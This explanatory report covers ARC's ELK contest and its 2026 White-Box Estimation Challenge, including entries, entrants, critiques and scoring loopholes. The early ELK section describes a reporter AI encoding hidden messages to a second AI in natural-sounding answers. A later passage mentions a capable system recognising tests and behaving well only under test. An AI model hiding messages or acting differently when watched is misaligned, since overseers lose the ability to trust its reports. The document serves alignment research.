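Sixteen of the winning entries, by far the largest group, proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. If a world where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answers in both. The direct translator's answers differ, so they carry more information. Rewarding varied answers alone would not work, because a reporter could vary them at random. The second AI is there to ensure that the information is useful.

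In the version by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the part of the system that predicts the rest of the video can learn about the world only by querying the reporter. Some training videos cannot be predicted well without understanding something that humans do not. A human simulator would leave that out of its answers and make the predictions worse, so training should move towards the direct translator.

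In the first counterexample, the reporter hides messages to a second AI in its answers. Suppose there are eight equally natural ways of saying that the diamond is in the vault. Choosing one of them conveys three bits, since 2³ = 8, so a thousand such answers convey 3,000 bits without a human noticing. The reporter could also use questions whose answers people don't know, and let "yes" and "no" stand for whatever the second AI needs. It would then be very useful to the second AI while telling the owner only what the owner already believed. ARC thought that such channels are essentially always available, so entries defeated by this counterexample got only an honourable mention.

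Entrants repaired the idea mainly by restricting the wording, for example by asking only questions with a few possible answers, and by requiring all the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers. Such repairs could make a code require much more computation.

The harder counterexample gets around them. Given a video, a person would consider many complete and consistent worlds possible, and the reporter can send a message by choosing which one to describe. For instance, what is happening on the far side of the moon has no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can give any answer about it. The builder could ban irrelevant questions, but whenever a person thinks the camera might be compromised, much about the vault itself is also uncertain. The reporter can then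 choose even its answer to "Has someone tampered with the camera?" to fit the code.

This works only if the reporter can encode messages in its choice of world without too much computation. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these entries full prizes. Krakovna and colleagues agreed that their penalty did not handle the general case. An entrant could win at least $5,000 for an idea that ARC then showed to be inadequate, which makes sense if the aim is to find people who can do this kind of research.

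### Who took part, and what became of them

ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

Karnofsky's entry suggests that people with little technical training could contribute. With almost no formal technical education, Karnofsky spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the problem, much of it while walking, and produced proposals that ARC valued at $15,000. ARC did not pay the prize because Karnofsky, as a board member, was not eligible. Karnofsky had, however, spent a lot of time discussing AI with Christiano. Entrants needed a rough idea of how deep learning works and what a Bayes net is, which is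 far less than Kosoy's agenda requires.

Of the winners, Jacob Hilton ended up closest to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* credits him with $10,000 for one proposal and a share of $5,000 for another, written with Holly Mandel. He is now ARC's executive director, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the site of MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, the kind of background such a contest is meant to attract, but he had already worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). The contest therefore did not introduce him to the field, though it may have helped ARC recruit him.

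Marks is a better candidate for an outsider whom the contest brought in. He won $20,000, the most anyone received, while working on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory with no connection to AI. He joined the MATS programme that summer, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*. According to his Harvard home page, *Samuel Marks*, he finished his doctorate in May 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability. He now leads a team at Anthropic. This order of events closely fits the hope behind the contest, but it does not show that Marks would have stayed in number theory otherwise, since he may already have been leaving the field when he entered.

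Many of the other winners were in the field or close to it. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar were DeepMind researchers. Carl Shulman, like Karnofsky, had discussed the report with its authors before publication. Abram Demski and John Maxwell had both won money in an earlier alignment contest.

The clearest account of the contest drawing someone into alignment is about Tamera, who is not on the list of winners. A reviewer on LessWrong, who had recently moved to Berkeley and entered the contest, invited her, as a friend, to come and work on ELK there. She came, got to know other alignment researchers, moved to Berkeley and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer thought ELK had sped this up a lot, but that it might have happened anyway. Tamera already had a background in machine learning, and the two knew each other through an effective altruism group, so recruiting her took an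 invitation from a friend as well as a well-written problem, as was also true of the MIRI workshops.

The reviewer also describes weekend retreats devoted to ELK, and a subculture of junior researchers who used it to test whether they were suited to theoretical work. The reviewer guesses that at least 100 people engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. Nobody counted them, but the 197 proposals make the lower figure easy to believe.

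### What readers objected to

The same reviewer was not persuaded by the worst-case standard and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe. The reviewer found the reasons ARC gave in the report inadequate and wanted to know what would change ARC's mind, such as very powerful AI being two years away. This is a reasonable complaint about ARC's research strategy, but the standard was practical for a contest because an entrant and a judge can agree much more easily that a strategy fails in a described world than that it makes catastrophe 2% less likely.

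A second complaint was that the report lacked context. People in Berkeley asked whether ELK was the whole of alignment and where the predictor was supposed to come from. Christiano answered some of these questions in later comments. The report says that a solution could help researchers construct a reward they would be happy for an AI to maximise, but that a model might still behave well in training and seek power afterwards. That discussion comes near the end of a very long document, and some readers never reached it. Another reviewer praised the report as an example of how to present a concrete problem so that more people work on alignment, but admitted giving up after a few pages.

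### An earlier prize with no set problem

Christiano had already helped fund a broader contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from November 2017 to the end of 2018 and accepted any technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) were delighted with the first round and raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. But entries fell over the four rounds, from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10 (LessWrong, 2022). The organisers ended the prize after awarding about $60,000 in all.

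In the comments on *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's post on the final round, one organiser doubted that anyone would do good work for a mere chance at $5,000. Several readers said the winners seemed to be professionals who would have done the work anyway, which was not entirely fair. One winner had been researching molecule design and had developed the winning idea in spare time. Kosoy, who won in the first round, said the essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not have appeared when it did without the prize, and Garrabrant said much the same about a winning post. So the open contest did get work written, though largely by people already in the field.

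Posing a definite problem with worked examples probably helped ELK draw 197 proposals, since entrants could see what a good contribution looked like and had only to make another. But ARC also offered far more money than the earlier prize had, and the reviewer in Berkeley notes that several efforts to bring people into the field were growing at the same time. ARC did not run a second contest on ELK, so nobody knows whether the number of entries would have fallen as it did for the earlier prize.

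### ELK in 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Nobody appears to have found a strategy that survives every counterexample. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists an active project, led by Francis Rhys Ward, to formalise and mitigate the ELK problem, and also lists a grant for Kosoy's agenda. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project at the research group that used ELK as a starting point for studying real models.

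Marks still works on a question close to the one he entered the contest to answer. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, his team aims, among other things, to detect when language models are lying, including when this is hard to tell from their inputs and outputs alone. ARC now works on the theory of how to understand a network from its internals.

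## ARC's 2026 contest with an automatic score

In 2026 ARC ran a contest on a small part of that theory, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. ARC wanted better white-box methods, which use a network's weights as well as its outputs. Prizes totaled more than $150,000. A program scored every submission, whereas ARC had judged the ELK proposals by hand.

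### The task and the score

Entrants get the weights of a random neural network and have to estimate its average output. In Phase 1, the first round with prizes, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons. For that size, AIcrowd defines the network by

h₀ = x,  hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, 32.

- x is the input, a list of 256 independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
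- Wᵢ is the 256 × 256 table of weights for layer i. The weights are also random, with a variance of 2/256, which keeps signals from dying out or exploding as they pass through the layers.
- ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone.
- hᵢ is the list of 256 outputs from layer i.

The target is E[h₃₂], the average of each final output over all possible inputs.

The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. One run takes 32 × 256 × 256 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 4.2 million operations. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) gives the budget as 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, which is enough for about 65,000 runs.

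If an output has variance V, the average of k runs has an expected squared error of V/k, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the typical error. One entrant estimated V at about 0.0405 for these networks, which means 65,000 runs should give a mean squared error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The grader's sampler got 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. AIcrowd marked the answers against reference values from a billion runs per network, which have a much smaller error.

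The score also depends on cost. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives it as the average, over all the test networks, of

MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where MSE is the mean squared error over the 256 final outputs, C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower is better. Using less than a tenth of the budget earns no further discount, and an entry that exceeds the budget has its answer replaced with zeros. (The main contest page gives an older version with 0.5 in place of 0.1.)

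Under this formula, plain sampling gets the same score however many runs it uses. With 6,500 runs, its error is ten times larger but it uses a tenth of the budget, so the score is still about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. To beat that score, a method has to be more accurate than sampling for the same number of operations.

Formulas can do this in the first layer without any runs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4. Its total input is normal with variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5, and its average output after ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. But the first layer's outputs are not normal, and they are correlated because they share inputs, so the formulas are approximations from the second layer on.

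### From random networks to dangerous behaviour

*Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why ARC asks for the average output of a random network, a number with no use in itself. Suppose a second AI system, a catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a model's behaviour is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average output of the model and detector combined is then the probability of catastrophe. Developers could search for the inputs that raise this probability while training the model to lower it.

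Sampling is an impractical way to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see that happen. Someone who knew the three conditions could instead estimate their probabilities separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system would recognise a test and behave well.

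ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the list of its weights. This explanation would let a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. A mechanistic method deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples, though ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and people may not be able to understand it.

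So far ARC has results for part of the first step. Hilton (2026) reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that ARC's formulas beat sampling on random networks that are wide enough, both in theory and in practice. The formulas break down as the networks get deeper. Hilton compares the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which he expects to be much harder.

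*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the rest of the plan. Software would monitor training, record structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. Apart from some progress on small trained two-layer networks, all of this is speculative. The plan also needs a detector that a smarter model cannot fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem. Even a perfect solution to the contest would therefore leave most of the plan untested.

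### Why sampling won Phase 1

Phase 1 ran from 18 June to 10 August and drew 311 entrants, according to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd. jamesrahenry counted twenty participants who published their findings, which is a small and selective sample. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own. Almost none of those 864 had a public explanation.

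ARC had expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but the best published ones in Phase 1 were all forms of it. At this depth, each layer passes on the errors of earlier layers at about full size and adds its own. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which jamesrahenry compiled from the contest forum in August, reports a test in which also tracking how skewed the distributions are improved the accuracy of formulas 46-fold at depth 4, but only 1.3-fold at depth 32. Another entrant gave a formula method the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know, and found that it would still have placed only about fifth, so better programming would not have been enough to win.

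The successful entrants chose their samples more carefully. Doubling the input of one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams separately arrived at the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over a sphere. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a set of this kind and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

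Kellen Heraty then proved that the full set is within 0.024% of the best possible fixed set of its size that gives no direction a negative weight. The proof assumes an idealised network of unlimited width. The contest produced this theorem within two months of opening Phase 1, though the theorem concerns a kind of method that ARC is less interested in.

### Loopholes in the score

ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the program that counts operations. Many submissions did exploit it, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) explains. The program counted an operation on a 64-bit number the same as one on a 32-bit number, so entrants packed two numbers into one. It didn't count moving data, so they precomputed large tables and looked up values without adding to their totals. Some ran efficient sampling on many processor cores outside the counter, at a rate meant for a single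 core. AIcrowd changed the rates, regraded the affected submissions and extended the deadline by ten days.

These repairs left at least one bug. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes how an entrant called mliston found an operation whose additions were not counted, which roughly doubled the budget. mliston used it to get a score near the top ten, then reported the bug and declared the score invalid.

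Two entries at the top of the leaderboard scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, respectively thousands and hundreds of times better than plain sampling. No published technique came close. AIcrowd removed both entries in its final public rescoring, apparently without saying why. The new leader still scored about 35 times better than plain sampling, and its method was also unpublished.

Some entrants tuned their programs to the 50 networks used for the public scores. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but the same amount on every private one. AIcrowd replied that it would decide the prizes using newly generated networks. The automatic score saved ARC from judging hundreds of proposals, but AIcrowd and the entrants who reported faults did a lot of work to keep it reliable.

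### Phase 2

For Phase 2 the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make formula methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The budget rose to 2⁴¹ operations, again enough for about 65,000 runs. All meaningful arithmetic now had to go through the counter, so AIcrowd banned compiled code, outside numerical libraries and parallel threads. Submissions closed on 17 October.

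The new shape alone gave a basic formula method a large advantage over plain sampling. In the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared the two with equal compute. Their errors were about equal at the Phase 1 size, but at the Phase 2 size the formula's error was about an eighth of sampling's.

Entrants then did much better. The best public account is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team that was in tenth place out of 139 on 10 September. Its score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ was more than 200 times better than plain sampling and about 70 times better than the strongest example in the starter kit. The method builds on the algorithm in ARC's paper, which would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo reduced this by reorganising the calculation, and roughly halved the error by approximating a further correction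 from the covariances with a single number per layer. The reason this approximation works is unknown. The leader at the time had a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, half of 504aldo's.

This is good evidence that ARC's kind of method can be made much better on random networks of moderate depth. But the evidence comes from the public leaderboard, and the final rankings depend on the unseen networks. A forum participant said winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of early December neither phase's final results appear to be public.

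### Prizes for ideas

Phase 1 offered $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores, and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 doubled these prizes. The contest also offered awards of $500 to $5,000 for helping the community, for example by reporting bugs.

ARC awards the algorithmic prizes at its own discretion, to whichever method it thinks most improves understanding of white-box estimation. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can decipher. Such entries cannot be distinguished by score from entries with a new idea. ARC has to read the write-ups to judge them because it cannot define "mechanistic" formally.

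ARC had hoped to find a formal substitute. The squared error of sampling after k runs is V/k, and the sum V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that the sum of its squared errors stays finite. AI systems could then have searched for methods with that property. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one form of the conjecture. They checked the counterexample in Lean. The main version of the conjecture is very likely false too. Even if it were true, the property would be an imperfect test, because some clever sampling methods have it without being mechanistic. None of this refutes the matching sampling principle.

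### People, or people directing AI systems

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, because progress on some of its core problems might now come from repeatedly improving a measured score, and language models were quickly getting better at such work. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls this a worthwhile experiment but says ARC might not be able to learn anything general from code written mainly by models. It also describes ARC's earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda. The ELK contest was largely a way to teach people a problem and find colleagues, whereas ARC wanted the algorithms from this one, and the announcement does not mention hiring.

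Entrants relied heavily on language models to look for answers, whereas Levine had used them to write problems for mathematicians. In nearly every write-up from the last wave of Phase 1, entrants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under a person's direction. Andrei Bulzan submitted an 82-page report without having edited a line of code by hand. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Claude also wrote all of 504aldo's code, although 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit.

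Some entrants learned much more than others. One replied to the census that an AI setup had done most of the work and that "I was kind of worthless this phase 1". Others checked each other's mathematics closely. After 504aldo published everything, another team tested the unexplained approximation and found a labelling mistake in the write-up, and a third found a setting that needed less computation by changing one line. But thirteen submissions under other people's accounts were exact copies of 504aldo's code. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone could do alignment research, and a long report may not be much better evidence if a model wrote it. In the thread *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, a reader of Bulzan's report suggested a limit of about ten pages because reports written by language models were so hard to read.

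ARC does not appear to have announced any hires or collaborations from the contest, though it may be too early to expect them. Its work with OpenAI on the failed conjecture was separate from the contest. ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on that conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.
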